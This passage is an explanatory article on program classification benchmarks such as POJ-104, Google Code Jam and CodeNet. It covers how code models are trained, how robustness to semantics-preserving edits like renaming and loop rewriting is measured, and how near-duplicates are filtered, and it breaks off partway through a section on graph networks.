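# Program classification benchmarks for evaluating the robustness of code models

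## What is a program classification benchmark, and what does robustness mean for a code model?

A program classification benchmark is a collection of programs sorted into labelled classes, with a procedure for scoring how well a model assigns new programs to those classes. In the main benchmarks, each class corresponds to one programming exercise and contains different people's solutions to it. A code model, meaning any trained model that takes code as input, learns from part of the collection and then predicts the classes of the remaining programs. To measure robustness, researchers edit the test programs so that they look different but still solve the same exercise, and check whether the model's predictions stay correct.

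### Classes, labels and clean accuracy

Suppose an exercise asks for a program that reads a whole number n between 1 and 1000 and prints the sum of the whole numbers from 1 to n. Here are the working lines of two solutions in C, where `scanf` reads the input and `printf` prints the result.

```c
// Program A
int n, total = 0;
scanf("%d", &n);
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
    total = total + i;
}
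printf("%d\n", total);
```

```c
// Program B
int n;
scanf("%d", &n);
printf("%d\n", n * (n + 1) / 2);
```

Program A adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time, and Program B computes the same sum with a formula. Both print 10 for n = 4. A third program solves a different exercise, the sum of the squares from 1 to n, and prints 30 for the same input.

```c
// Program C
int n, total = 0;
scanf("%d", &n);
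for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
    total = total + i * i;
}
printf("%d\n", total);
```

Programs A and B belong to one class and Program C to another. The label is the class name, in practice usually the exercise's ID number. A and C differ by two symbols, while A and B have no loop in common, so a model that relied on overall resemblance would wrongly group A with C. Puri, Kung and colleagues (2021) point out in their paper on *CodeNet*, a dataset of this kind, that programs differing in a single symbol can behave very differently.

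*A Game-Based Framework to Compare Program Classifiers and Evaders* (Damásio, Canesche and colleagues, 2023) formally defines program classification, which it calls algorithm classification. Given a set of problems f₁, f₂, …, fₘ and a program s that solves one of them, the task is to find the fᵢ that s solves. Program classification differs from code summarisation, where a model writes a description of the program, because the set of possible answers is finite and fixed beforehand.

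Researchers divide the labelled programs into training, validation and test sets. The model learns from the training set by adjusting its internal numbers until its predicted labels match the known ones. Researchers use the validation set to choose settings, such as how long to train, and hold back the test set for scoring at the end. In *Convolutional Neural Networks over Tree Structures for Programming Language Processing*, Mou, Li and colleagues (2016) randomly split their POJ-104 dataset, which has 104 classes, in the ratio 3:1:1.

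Clean accuracy is the share of unedited test programs that a model labels correctly. A classifier that labels 180 of 200 test programs correctly has a clean accuracy of 90%. With 104 classes of equal size, random guessing would score just under 1%.

### Three views of a program

A programmer might type the line `int a = b + c;`, which creates a whole-number variable `a` and stores the sum of `b` and `c` in it. A model can work from this line in a form other than the typed text.

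The plainest view is a list of tokens, the smallest units that mean something in the language. This line has seven:

```
int   a   =   b   +   c   ;
```

Some models process tokens in order, while others only count them. Puri and colleagues' simplest classifier counted certain operators and keywords and ignored variable names.

A parser, the part of a compiler that works out the grammar of the code, turns the tokens into a syntax tree, which shows which constructs sit inside which others:

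```
declaration of a
├── type: int
└── addition
    ├── variable: b
    └── variable: c
```

The tree for a whole program also has nodes for loops, conditions and functions. The programs that Mou and colleagues used averaged about 190 nodes, and there were only 44 kinds of node across all of them.

The third view is the intermediate representation, the simplified instruction language into which a compiler translates source code before it produces machine code. The compiler toolkit LLVM has a widely used one, at a low enough level that many programming languages can map onto it. Damásio and colleagues show what remains of the example line after LLVM has translated and tidied it:

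```
%add = add i32 %c, %b
```

This instruction adds two 32-bit whole numbers and names the result `%add`. The variable `a` no longer appears. A model that uses instructions can be as simple as one that uses tokens. For example, an opcode histogram counts how many instructions of each kind (additions, jumps, memory reads) a program contains.

The view of a program that a model receives partly determines which edits can affect its predictions. If a model receives only the node types in a syntax tree, renaming every variable leaves its input unchanged, so its prediction cannot change. A model that receives full tokens may change its prediction after the same edit. A good score after renaming may therefore reflect what the designers removed from the input, and by itself is weak evidence of what the model learned.

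### Why classifiers are statistical

No algorithm can be an exact classifier, one that correctly determines for every program whether it solves a given exercise. The argument starts from the fact that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether the program eventually stops (the halting problem).

Suppose there were an exact test for "this program solves the sum exercise". For any program P and input x, we could build a new program that runs P on x, discards the output, and then behaves like Program A. If P stops on x, the new program solves the sum exercise. If P runs forever, the new program never prints a sum. Running the test on the new program would therefore show whether P stops on x, which is impossible to decide in general. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951, extends this to every property of what programs compute, except the trivial ones that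 all programs have or none has.

Damásio and colleagues conclude that a perfect classifier is impossible and that practical ones are therefore statistical. *On the Precision of Dynamic Program Fingerprints Based on Performance Counters* (da Silva, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) gives the same reason. However, the theorem is about arbitrary programs, and a benchmark makes the task easier by guaranteeing that each program solves one of the listed problems. If those problems also accept the same inputs, one could classify a program by running it. For n = 2, Programs A and B print 3 and Program C prints 5, which is enough to determine their labels. But many classifiers work from the code without running it, and in uses such as malware detection nobody guarantees that an incoming program solves a listed problem. Classifiers that work from the code learn which of its features tend to go with which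 label.

Rice's theorem also limits how robust a classifier can be. A classifier that accepts any program, uses at least two labels, and always gives the same label to programs with the same behaviour would decide a nontrivial property of behaviour, which the theorem rules out. Robustness is therefore always relative to a stated set of edits. *A Categorical Basis for Robust Program Analysis* (2026) says that in program analysis generally, identical results for all equivalent programs are desirable but unattainable.

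### Robustness to an edit

Here is Program A with the variables `total` and `i` renamed to `q` and `k`, and the `for` loop rewritten as a `while` loop.

```c
// Program A, edited
int n, q = 0;
scanf("%d", &n);
int k = 1;
while (k <= n) {
    q = q + k;
    k++;
}
printf("%d\n", q);
```

The edited program prints the same number as the original for every input, so its label should stay the same. A classifier is robust to this edit on this program if it predicts the correct label both before and after the edit. Some studies measure only whether the two predictions agree, which is a weaker test because a classifier that gave every program the same label would always pass. These two edits are still standard. For example, *Invariant Pretraining for Robust Code Representations* (2026) includes both among the six rewrites it applies to test programs for classification.

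Programmers choose names to describe what code does, so a model may rely on the names instead of following the code. Renaming can reveal this. *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding* (2026) describes a language model that was asked to simulate, step by step, a Java program that computes the number of ways to choose 2 items from 3. The model instead picked up on the method name `binomialCoefficient` and calculated the answer from the textbook formula, an approach that works only if the name is accurate.

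Variable names have caused classifiers to mislabel programs. *COSET* (Wang and Christodorescu, 2019) describes a program that prints a chessboard pattern, using `col` for its outer loop and `row` for its inner one. Most programs in the dataset had the two names the other way round. All three source-code models tested misclassified the program, and the researchers traced the error to the swapped names.

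Converting the `for` loop to a `while` loop is mostly mechanical. The starting step (`k = 1`) moves in front of the loop and the update (`k++`) moves to the end of the body. Xu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, describe an exception involving the C instruction `continue`, which skips the rest of the current pass through a loop. In a `for` loop the update still runs after a `continue`, but in the converted `while` loop the `continue` skips it. If the loop above skipped even numbers this way, `k` would reach 2 and stay there forever. An editing tool has to detect such cases, or the classifier will be marked wrong on programs that no longer do the same thing. Xu and colleagues exclude loops that their tool cannot convert safely and, where a program is complete enough to run, compare the outputs of the old and new versions.

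### Kinds of edit

The loop swap and the renaming are semantics-preserving edits, meaning that the program still gives the same output on every input. A label-preserving edit leaves the correct label unchanged. When the label is the exercise solved, every semantics-preserving edit is also label-preserving, because a program whose outputs have not changed still solves the exercise. But a label-preserving edit can change the program's semantics. Replacing Program A with Program B keeps the label, even though the two can give different outputs outside the permitted range. For n = −3, A prints 0 and B prints 3.

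Whether an edit is a fair test depends on what the labels mean as well as on what the edit does to the program. Bielik and Vechev (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness for Code*, studied models that predict the data type of each expression in a program. Changing the constant 1 to 2 alters what the program computes, but both are numbers, so the type label stays correct. In Wang and Christodorescu's dataset, the 38 labels name the strategy a program uses, so rewriting a bubble sort as a merge sort makes the old label wrong even though the sorted output is the same.

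Edits also differ in how researchers choose them. Fixed edits follow a rule that doesn't depend on the model being tested. Xu and colleagues, for example, generate their edited programs from a set of rules and a random seed, without using the predictions of the systems they test. Tests with fixed edits show how well a model handles a particular kind of variation.

Edits found by search depend on the model under attack. In *Adversarial Examples for Models of Code*, Yefet, Alon and Yahav (2019) define the goal for a program P that the model M labels correctly, M(P) = y. The attacker must find an equivalent program P′ for which M(P′) is a wrong label of the attacker's choice. A looser version accepts any wrong label. Researchers call a successful P′ an adversarial example.

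Program A has only three variables, but with 10,000 candidate names for each, there are about a trillion ways to rename them, even without changing the program's structure. A model can do well under fixed edits and badly under searched ones because a fixed rule tries only one or a few renamings, while a search continues until one causes an error or time runs out. A failed search is only weak evidence of robustness, since a better search might have succeeded.

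### Why use classification, and what depends on it

Testing a model on new inputs normally requires someone to work out the right answer for each input. Software testers call this the oracle problem. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025), a review of 45 papers, explains that testers usually get around this by checking a relation between two outputs whose correct values may be unknown. For example, a program that computes sines should give the same result for x and π − x. Similarly, a code model's prediction should not change when an edit to the code preserves the label.

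Classification suits this method well because the correct label is known before the edit and still holds after it, and scoring an answer only requires comparing two label IDs. Scoring a written summary of a program would require a human judge or a rough measure of text similarity. Edits can also change the correct answer, but Bielik and Vechev note that someone must then supply a way to compute the new one, often by analysing or running each edited program. Programs to classify are also plentiful, and da Silva and colleagues point to websites that set programming exercises and judge the submissions automatically. These sites' archives are already sorted by problem and contain many solutions by different people, along with test inputs for checking them.

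Program classification benchmarks are of interest mainly because of related tasks where somebody may have a motive to disguise code, since few people need to know which of 104 exercises a program solves. A student who copies an assignment can rename the variables and swap the loops in a few minutes, so a plagiarism detector is of little use if these edits defeat it. Malware authors disguise their programs to get past systems that identify known malware families. In vulnerability screening, code may vary without any attempt to deceive. Asgari and colleagues warn that a model that checks code before release could miss a known flaw because a developer wrote it in a different style.

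Clone detection, the task of deciding whether two pieces of code do the same thing, provides direct evidence of such failures. Xu and colleagues tested 25 combinations of detector and dataset that started with F1 scores above 90%. F1 penalises both missed clones and false alarms. When they applied their full set of 51 rewriting rules to one program in each pair, F1 fell by at least 10 percentage points for 21 of the 25 combinations.

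Robustness is still a problem for some large language models. In *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?*, Spiess, Devanbu and Barr (2026) asked models to predict the output of short Python programs before and after replacing the variable names with common but irrelevant ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, fell from 99.24% correct to about 76.4%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro started from the same score and fell only to 98.37%. GPT-5.2 also fell to 79.61% when the researchers changed only the programs' inputs, so misleading names cannot be the whole explanation for its first drop.

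## What do the datasets of labelled programs contain?

Most of the labelled programs in these benchmarks come from online judges, the exercise websites mentioned earlier. Suppose a student submits Program A, the loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n, as a solution to the sum exercise. The judge compiles the program, runs it on a set of test inputs, compares its outputs with the expected ones, and returns a verdict such as "Accepted" or "Wrong Answer". It also stores the program under the exercise's ID number, which later serves as the label.

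Researchers then collect the programs, either through an interface that the judge provides or by copying its web pages. *COFO* (Gautam, VenkataKeerthy and Upadrasta, 2025) describes a script that filtered the contest site Codeforces for accepted solutions, opened each one and copied the code. The script took at most 750 programs per language for each problem.

The researchers still have to decide which programs to keep, how many to include for each problem, and which to hold back for testing. An uneven collection can make a poor classifier look accurate. If 900 of 1,000 programs solved the same exercise, a classifier that always named that exercise would have a clean accuracy of 90%. Some datasets therefore include the same number of programs for every problem. The researchers may leave out the student's program because a tool fails to parse it, because it closely resembles another submission,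 or because it isn't selected in a random draw.

### POJ-104

Later datasets follow the pattern of POJ-104, which Mou and colleagues built from an online judge used for teaching. They randomly drew 500 programs for each of 104 problems, for a total of 52,000 programs in C or C++. The programs are short, averaging 36 lines and 190 syntax-tree nodes, but their sizes vary widely, with standard deviations of 19 lines and 106 nodes. The 3:1:1 split puts 31,200 programs in the training set and 10,400 in each of the validation and test sets. A classifier therefore trains on about 300 solutions to each problem and is tested on new solutions to the same problems.

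Problem 88, for example, asks for a program that prints the digits in a line of text. *MISIM* (Ye, Zhou and colleagues, 2020), a paper about a system that scores how similar two programs are, reproduces two correct solutions. One skips everything that is not a digit, reads each run of digits as a whole number, and prints the number. The other copies the line into memory and checks it one character at a time, printing each digit it finds. The two programs share a label, as Programs A and B do, although they have almost no code in common and are not quite equivalent. For a text containing 007, the first prints 7 and the second prints 007.

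POJ-104 provides little besides the code and the label. It has no verdicts or test inputs, and it does not record whether each program is in C or C++. This mixture causes problems for tools that expect one language. Ye and colleagues removed the programs they could not parse or compile, which left 45,780 of the 52,000. Two papers that report results on POJ-104 may therefore have used different programs.

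### POJ-104 as a retrieval task

POJ-104 is also used to test retrieval, which doesn't require the model to predict a label. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2021) included it for this purpose in *CodeXGLUE*, a collection of 14 datasets for ten programming tasks. The model receives one program as a query and has to rank other programs so that those solving the same problem come first. According to *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025), being included in CodeXGLUE helped make POJ-104 a common choice in research on clone detection.

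For the retrieval task, Lu and colleagues split the dataset by problem instead of by program. The training set has all 500 solutions to each of 64 problems (32,000 programs), the validation set has those for another 16 (8,000), and the test set has those for the remaining 24 (12,000). The classification task tests a model on new solutions to problems from its training set, while the retrieval task tests it on new problems. A retrieval model therefore needs a general way of comparing programs, because learning what solutions to particular problems look like is not enough.

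The score is mean average precision at R, or MAP@R. Here R is the number of correct programs that there are to find, which is 499 for POJ-104 because the query itself does not count. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) gives the formula for one query:

```
MAP@R = (P(1) + P(2) + ... + P(R)) / R
```

P(i) is the share of correct programs among the first i in the ranking if the program in position i is correct, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average over all queries.

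Suppose there are three correct programs to find, so R = 3, and the model's top three are correct, wrong, correct. Then P(1) = 1, P(2) = 0 and P(3) = 2/3, and the score is (1 + 0 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.56. If the wrong program came first instead, the score would be (0 + 1/2 + 2/3)/3, or about 0.39. The model finds two of the three programs in both cases, but MAP@R is higher when they are ranked earlier. A MAP@R of 0.56 is not comparable with a clean accuracy of 56%, because a classifier only has to choose one label, while a retrieval model has to rank hundreds of correct programs above the wrong ones.

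### Google Code Jam

A set of 104 student exercises is small and fairly simple. Google Code Jam, a yearly programming contest, had harder problems and many more entrants. The GCJ dataset covers the contests from 2008 to 2020. Puri and colleagues report that it contains 332 problems and about 2.4 million programs in 20 languages.

Ye and colleagues used the C and C++ programs for 297 of these problems, a subset now known as GCJ-297. After they removed programs that did not parse or compile, 282,375 were left. They split the programs by problem, with 237 problems for training, 29 for validation and 31 for testing, because they were studying similarity rather than classification.

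Unlike POJ-104, GCJ-297 is unbalanced. It averages about 950 programs per problem overall, but about 1,260 in the validation set and 740 in the test set. Anyone who uses it for classification has to discard programs from the popular problems or report a separate score for each class. GCJ also has no verdicts, test inputs or list of duplicates.

Google ended the contest in 2023. Before its website closed, the Codeforces user zibada published a copy of 716 problems, with their test data and about 3.5 million submitted files, in *Google Code Jam Archive* (2023). This copy provides some of what GCJ lacks. Researchers have returned to such archives to study authorship. For example, *Evaluating Static and Process Evidence for Code Authorship in Programming Education* (2026) uses 707,101 Code Jam files.

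### CodeNet and its four benchmarks

CodeNet, which Puri and colleagues at IBM released in 2021, is far larger than either. It has 13,916,868 submissions to 4,053 problems from two online judges, AIZU and AtCoder. The programs are in 55 languages, but C++ accounts for 57% of them and the six most common languages for 95%. Most of the problems are at the level of high school or the first years of university.

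A typical file in CodeNet has the path `data/p00023/C++/s006384060.cpp`, which gives the problem, the language and the submission. A separate table records each program's anonymous user ID, submission time, running time, memory use and the judge's verdict. Of the submissions, 53.6% were accepted and 29.5% gave wrong answers. The rest failed in other ways, such as crashing, running too long or not compiling. CodeNet also includes the problem descriptions, and sample inputs with expected outputs for about half of the problems, which account for 98.5% of the submissions.

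Whether a program with the verdict "Wrong Answer" belongs to a problem's class depends on how the class is defined. Damásio and colleagues include only programs that solve the problem, whereas Puri and colleagues include any program submitted to it. CodeNet's users can apply the stricter definition by keeping only accepted programs, but the POJ-104 files do not allow this filtering.

Few researchers train on all of CodeNet. Puri and colleagues extracted four benchmarks from it, each named after its programming language and number of problems. C++1000 has 500 programs per problem, while C++1400, Python800 and Java250 have 300. Each problem is a class, so random guesses would be right only 0.07% of the time on C++1400, which has the most problems.

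For classification, Puri and colleagues hold back 20% of the programs for testing and divide the rest 4:1 between training and validation. For their graph-based models, they use 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. For retrieval, they split by problem, as Lu and colleagues do. *CONCORD* (2023), a paper on training models to recognise clones, reports such a split of Java250, with 37,500 programs for training, 18,600 for validation and 18,900 for testing. At 300 programs per problem, that is 125, 62 and 63 problems.

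Puri and colleagues apply several filters to the programs in the four benchmarks. They leave out programs that consist largely of dead code, which is code that has no effect on the result. They also require that their tools can convert each program into tokens, a simplified syntax tree and a graph. This requirement guarantees that every model can process every program, but it also excludes code that is too unusual for the tools from the test set.

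Another filter removes repeated problems. If the sum exercise appeared under two IDs, a classifier would have no basis for choosing between them. Puri and colleagues first searched for identical problem descriptions. They then looked for pairs of problems whose solutions included many near-duplicates, and read their descriptions to check whether the problems were the same.

### The near-duplicate rule

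Near-duplicates are programs whose tokens overlap almost entirely. They can inflate clean accuracy, because a classifier that has memorised a program from the training set will also recognise a near-copy in the test set. Puri and colleagues took their method for finding near-duplicates from Miltiadis Allamanis's *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication* (2018), a study of how repeated code distorts machine learning results.

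The method compares two programs by their Jaccard similarity, which is the number of tokens they share divided by the number of tokens in the two combined. Puri and colleagues calculate it twice, after dropping comments and preprocessor lines such as `#include`. The set version counts each distinct token once. The multiset version counts every occurrence, so if one program has four semicolons and the other has six, they share four out of six. Two programs are near-duplicates if their set similarity is at least 0.9 and their multiset similarity is at least 0.8.

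Programs A and C from the previous section differ in one line:

```c
total = total + i;        // Program A: sum of the numbers
total = total + i * i;    // Program C: sum of their squares
```

The working lines of Program A contain 44 tokens, of which 22 are distinct. Program C has the same 44 plus a `*` and another `i`, for a total of 46 tokens, of which 23 are distinct. The set similarity is therefore 22/23 and the multiset similarity 44/46, both about 0.96. The table below compares this pair with two others, in which the second program is Program A with its variables renamed.

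| Program A compared with | Set similarity | Multiset similarity | Near-duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program C | 22/23 = 0.96 | 44/46 = 0.96 | Yes |
| A copy with `total` renamed | 21/23 = 0.91 | 40/48 = 0.83 | Yes |
| A copy with `total` and `i` renamed | 20/24 = 0.83 | 36/52 = 0.69 | No |

The rule treats A and C as near-duplicates although they solve different exercises. If the filter compares programs across problems as well as within them, it will delete one of the two and remove a good test of whether a classifier notices small differences that matter. Because similar programs can solve different problems, Puri and colleagues also had to read the problem descriptions before merging two problems.

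The rule also misses a copy in which someone has renamed two variables, so the copy could end up in the training set while the original is in the test set. In a longer program, two new names would affect a smaller share of the tokens, so a copier would have to rename more variables to escape the filter. Removing near-duplicates would still leave in the disguised copies that a robustness test is about.

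### A collection of programs that run

A program marked "Accepted" ran on the judge's computer some years ago, but it may not run on a researcher's computer today. In *A Comparative Study on the Accuracy and the Speed*, da Silva, Castrillon and Pereira (2025) needed working programs because some of their classifiers count instructions during execution. They found that some of CodeNet's C programs did not compile with their compiler, some had no inputs, and others crashed or never stopped.

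The collection contains only programs that compiled, ran without errors on every available input, and could be transformed by an obfuscation tool (a program that rewrites code to make it hard to understand). It has 700 classes with at least 500 programs in each, or at least 350,000 programs in total. The main experiments use 100 of these classes with 500 programs each, 80% for training and 20% for testing.

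Each class comes with exactly one input, and da Silva and colleagues checked that all programs in the class give the same output for it. They point out that this does not guarantee equivalence, because the programs may differ, crash or loop forever on other inputs. In the sum exercise, for example, Programs A and C both print 1 for n = 1, so that input would not distinguish a sum of numbers from a sum of squares. Similarly, an edit may break a program for some inputs even if the program still gives the right output for the one tested.

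The next table compares the collections whose labels are problems.

| Dataset | Programs | Problems | Languages | Judge verdicts | Test inputs | Duplicate information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| POJ-104 | 52,000 | 104 | C and C++, mixed | None | None | None |
| GCJ-297 | 282,375 | 297 | C and C++ | None | None | None |
| CodeNet | 13,916,868 | 4,053 | 55 | For each submission | For 51% of problems | Lists of near-duplicates and identical problems |
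| Java250 | 75,000 | 250 | Java | In CodeNet | In CodeNet | Near-duplicates removed |
| Python800 | 240,000 | 800 | Python | In CodeNet | In CodeNet | Near-duplicates removed |
| C++1000 | 500,000 | 1,000 | C++ | In CodeNet | In CodeNet | Near-duplicates removed |
| C++1400 | 420,000 | 1,400 | C++ | In CodeNet | In CodeNet | Near-duplicates removed |
| da Silva and colleagues (2025) | At least 350,000 | 700 | C | None, but all programs run | One per problem | None given |
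| COFO | 369,102 | 809 | C, C++, Java, Python | Accepted programs only | Yes | None given |

### Recent releases

COFO is the closest thing to a new general benchmark from 2025 or 2026. Gautam and colleagues posted their paper in March 2025, but they had prepared the text in January 2021, before CodeNet came out. Every program in COFO passed the judge's tests, and the dataset includes those tests along with topic tags such as "greedy" or "graph". Its classes are unbalanced, ranging from 10 to 2,632 programs with an average of 456, so a user who wanted 500 programs for every problem would have to drop many problems.

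Other recent collections resemble the older benchmarks but have different purposes. *Modeling Programming Skills with Source Code Embeddings for Context-aware Exercise Recommendation* (2026) recommends exercises using 12,912 C++ programs that students at a Brazilian university submitted for 112 problems between 2018 and 2025. Like POJ-104, this dataset contains student solutions to about a hundred problems, but it has a quarter as many programs. *Scaling Data Difficulty* (2026) presents MicroCoder, a dataset of contest problems for training models that write code. Such training requires problems with clear descriptions and many test cases, while a classification benchmark also needs hundreds of different solutions to each problem.

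### Labels for running time

Some benchmarks take programs from the same judges but label them by time complexity, which describes how running time grows with the input. Program A goes through its loop n times, so its running time is proportional to n, written O(n). Program B uses a formula that takes the same number of steps for any permitted n, so its running time is constant, written O(1). Replacing A with B therefore preserves the label in benchmarks that label programs by problem, but changes it in those that label them by complexity.

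*Learning based Methods for Code Runtime Complexity Prediction* (2019) introduced the first such dataset, which contains 932 Java programs from Codeforces labelled with five complexity classes. Baik, Hahn and colleagues (2024) expanded this in *CodeComplex* to 4,900 Java and 4,900 Python programs, with seven classes from constant to exponential and at least 500 programs per class in each language. They kept only correct programs and removed dead code and comments, since a comment might reveal the complexity class. Three experts labelled the programs independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The dataset has 8,820 programs for training and 980 for testing.

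Complexity labels are harder to assign than problem labels, and the code alone does not always determine them. Baik and colleagues give the example of a short Python program that loops over every string in its input. It appears to take longer for longer inputs, but the problem description specifies that there are always exactly three strings, so the correct label is O(1).

*BigO(Bench)* (2025) uses measurement instead of experts to label programs. It records the time and memory used by solutions to 3,105 contest problems and infers the labels from the resulting curves. This scales better than labelling by hand, but the classes are uneven, with 38% of the solutions taking linear time and 20% constant time. *CodeWalk* (2026) chains together several programs from a set of 277 Python programs in CodeComplex and asks a language model for the worst-case complexity of the whole chain. This makes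 many more questions possible than there are programs that experts had to label.

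## How are classifiers trained on these datasets, and how well do they score on unedited programs?

A classifier learns exercise labels and running-time labels by the same procedure. It converts each program into numbers, uses them to compute a score for every class, and predicts the class with the highest score. Classifiers differ most in how they convert programs into numbers, and that choice alone determines the results of some robustness tests, regardless of training.

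### From a program to a predicted label

Suppose there are three classes: the sum exercise, the sum of squares, and the factorial (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Suppose also that we represent each program by its number of `+` operators and its number of `*` operators. The `++` operator is separate and isn't counted. Program A then becomes (1, 0) and Program C becomes (1, 1).

A simple classifier multiplies each count by a weight and adds up the results. Partway through training, the weights might be these:

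```
score(sum)       =  2 × plus − 1 × times
score(squares)   =  1 × plus + 1 × times
score(factorial) = −1 × plus + 1 × times
```

Program C gets the scores 1, 2 and 0. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

```
p(sum)       = e^1 / (e^1 + e^2 + e^0) = 2.72 / 11.11 = 0.245
p(squares)   = e^2 / (e^1 + e^2 + e^0) = 7.39 / 11.11 = 0.665
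p(factorial) = e^0 / (e^1 + e^2 + e^0) = 1.00 / 11.11 = 0.090
```

The classifier correctly predicts "squares". Training also requires a measure of how wrong the probabilities are, usually the cross-entropy loss, −ln(p), where p is the probability the classifier gives the correct class. For Program C, the loss is −ln(0.665), or 0.41. It would be 0 if p were 1, and 1.10 if the classifier gave each of the three classes a probability of 1/3.

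Training then calculates the slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. In this classifier, the slope for a weight is the count it multiplies times (p − y), where y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. With a step size of 0.5, the two "squares" weights each rise by 0.167, the "sum" weights each fall by 0.122 and the "factorial" weights each fall by 0.045. The probability of "squares" for Program C rises to 0.772, and the loss drops to 0.26. In a network with several layers, backpropagation calculates the slopes layer by layer, starting from the output. One pass through the training set is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

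Program B, which computes the sum with the formula `n * (n + 1) / 2`, has one `+` and one `*`, the same counts as Program C. The classifier therefore gives both programs the same probabilities, whatever its weights. The training step that helped with Program C lowers Program B's probability of "sum", its correct label, from 0.245 to 0.159. The classifier would need another input, such as the number of loops, to tell the two programs apart.

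### Choosing the settings

Researchers choose settings such as the step size and the number of layers by training several versions of the model and keeping the one that does best on the validation set. Mou and colleagues chose their step size and network width this way. Puri and colleagues stopped training their graph networks once the validation loss had gone 20 epochs without falling. In *LLM-Based Embeddings for Program Analysis and Optimization*, Higgins and Alvarez (2026) also retrain the chosen model on the combined training and validation sets before testing it.

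A validation score tends to overstate the chosen model's accuracy, since researchers chose the model for that score. Mou and colleagues' best variant scored 94.4% accuracy on the validation set and 94.0% on the test set. Chance alone could explain a gap this small, but the gap would grow if researchers tried hundreds of combinations. Researchers therefore hold back the test set until they have made all their choices.

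### Counting tokens and nodes

The simplest real classifiers work like the example, with more counts and a better way of combining them. Puri and colleagues count only selected operators and keywords, 56 kinds for C++, 71 for Python and 81 for Java. They discard comments, identifiers (the names of variables and functions) and literals (constants such as `2` or `"yes"`). They scale each list of counts to the same overall magnitude, so that only the proportions matter and not the program's size. A small neural network trained on these proportions labels 64.5% of the C++1400 test programs correctly, far above chance. Training takes about three and a half minutes.

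Mou and colleagues trained a support vector machine (SVM), which looks for the boundary with the widest gap between classes, on counts of each kind of node in a program's syntax tree. A linear SVM, which can draw only flat boundaries, scored 52.0% on POJ-104. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF), which allows curved boundaries, scored 83.9% on the same counts. The counts evidently held much more information than the linear SVM could use. In a linear classifier, each additional loop always shifts a class's score by the same amount, so the classifier can't express a rule such as "exactly two loops".

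Counting small pieces of the tree, each made up of a node and its children, raised the RBF SVM's accuracy to 88.2%. These pieces capture some structure, such as whether an assignment is directly inside a loop. Other researchers instead count compiler instructions and classify the resulting opcode histograms with random forests, as a later section describes.

### Convolution over token sequences

Counts discard the order of the tokens. The expressions `a + b * b` and `a * b + b` contain the same tokens but compute different things. A convolutional network keeps the order. It assigns each kind of token a list of numbers, called a vector, which it adjusts during training. A filter then moves along the program, combining the vectors of a few neighbouring tokens at a time. With a window of three tokens, its output at one position is

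```
output = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + w3·x3 + b
```

where x1, x2 and x3 are the tokens' vectors, w1, w2 and w3 are lists of weights, and b is a constant. The weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a certain pattern of operators does so wherever the pattern occurs. Later layers combine the outputs of many filters.

Puri and colleagues gave such a network the same selection of tokens as their counting classifier, but kept the tokens in order. Accuracy on C++1400 rose from 64.5% to 93.7%. The network changed as well as the input, but the gain suggests that token order carries much of the information about the exercise.

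### Convolution over syntax trees

Neighbouring tokens do not always belong together. The last statement inside a loop and the first one after it are adjacent in the text, but they have different roles. Mou and colleagues therefore moved the filters over the syntax tree, with each window covering a node and its direct children. The output for a window with n nodes is

```
y = tanh(W_1 x_1 + W_2 x_2 + ... + W_n x_n + b)
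```

Here x_i is a vector of 30 numbers for the type of node i, and W_i is a table of weights that turns those 30 numbers into 600. The vector b holds 600 constants, and tanh maps each result into the range from −1 to 1. Each of the 600 numbers in the output y corresponds to one pattern that the network has learned to detect.

A node may have any number of children, so the network can't store a separate weight table for every position. Mou and colleagues store only three, W_top, W_left and W_right. The parent uses W_top, and child number p of n uses a mixture of the others:

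```
W = (1 − r) W_left + r W_right,    where r = (p − 1) / (n − 1)
```

The leftmost of three children gets W_left, the rightmost gets W_right, and the middle one gets half of each. For the addition in `int a = b + c;`, the calculation is

```
y = tanh(W_top x_addition + W_left x_variable + W_right x_variable + b)
```

Both children have the type "variable", so they have the same vector even if their names differ. Ignoring the children's order lowered validation accuracy from 94.4% to 93.1%.

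Before the convolution, a "coding" layer mixes a summary of each node's children into the node's vector, which gives the network information from below the window. Removing this layer lowered accuracy by about two points. Mou and colleagues also pretrained the node vectors without labels, by predicting each node from its children. This shortened the main training by nearly a third but had little effect on final accuracy.

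After the convolution, a program with 190 nodes has 190 outputs of 600 numbers each, while a longer program has more. The pooling step reduces them to a fixed size by taking the largest value of each number anywhere in the tree:

```
z_k = max(y_1k, y_2k, ..., y_mk)
```

With three nodes and two detectors, outputs of (0.2, −0.5), (0.9, 0.1) and (−0.3, 0.4) would give (0.9, 0.4). This result keeps the highest output from each detector, but not where or how often its pattern appears. Two ordinary layers then turn the 600 values into 104 class scores for the softmax. This network scored 94.0% on POJ-104, 5.8 percentage points more than the RBF SVM trained on counts of tree pieces.

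Performance was lower on code from outside online judges. Bui, Jiang and Yu (2017), in *Cross-Language Learning for Program Classification using Bilateral Tree-Based Convolutional Neural Networks*, collected about 7,000 C++ and Java programs from GitHub for six algorithms, including quicksort and breadth-first search. They joined two tree networks and trained them to judge whether a C++ program and a Java program implement the same algorithm. To label a C++ program, they compared it with one Java example of each algorithm and chose the best match. This was correct for 80.5% of 1,000 programs, compared with 17% for random guessing. The task is harder than Mou and colleagues' in one respect, because the classifier has to match programs across languages. The labels also came from search queries instead of a judge's tests.

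### Graph networks

A graph network passes information along the edges of a tree or any other graph. In each layer, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours and combines them with its own. In the graph isomorphism network (GIN), one of the two types that Puri and colleagues used, the update is roughly

```
new vector of a node = network(own vector + sum of its neighbours' vectors)
```

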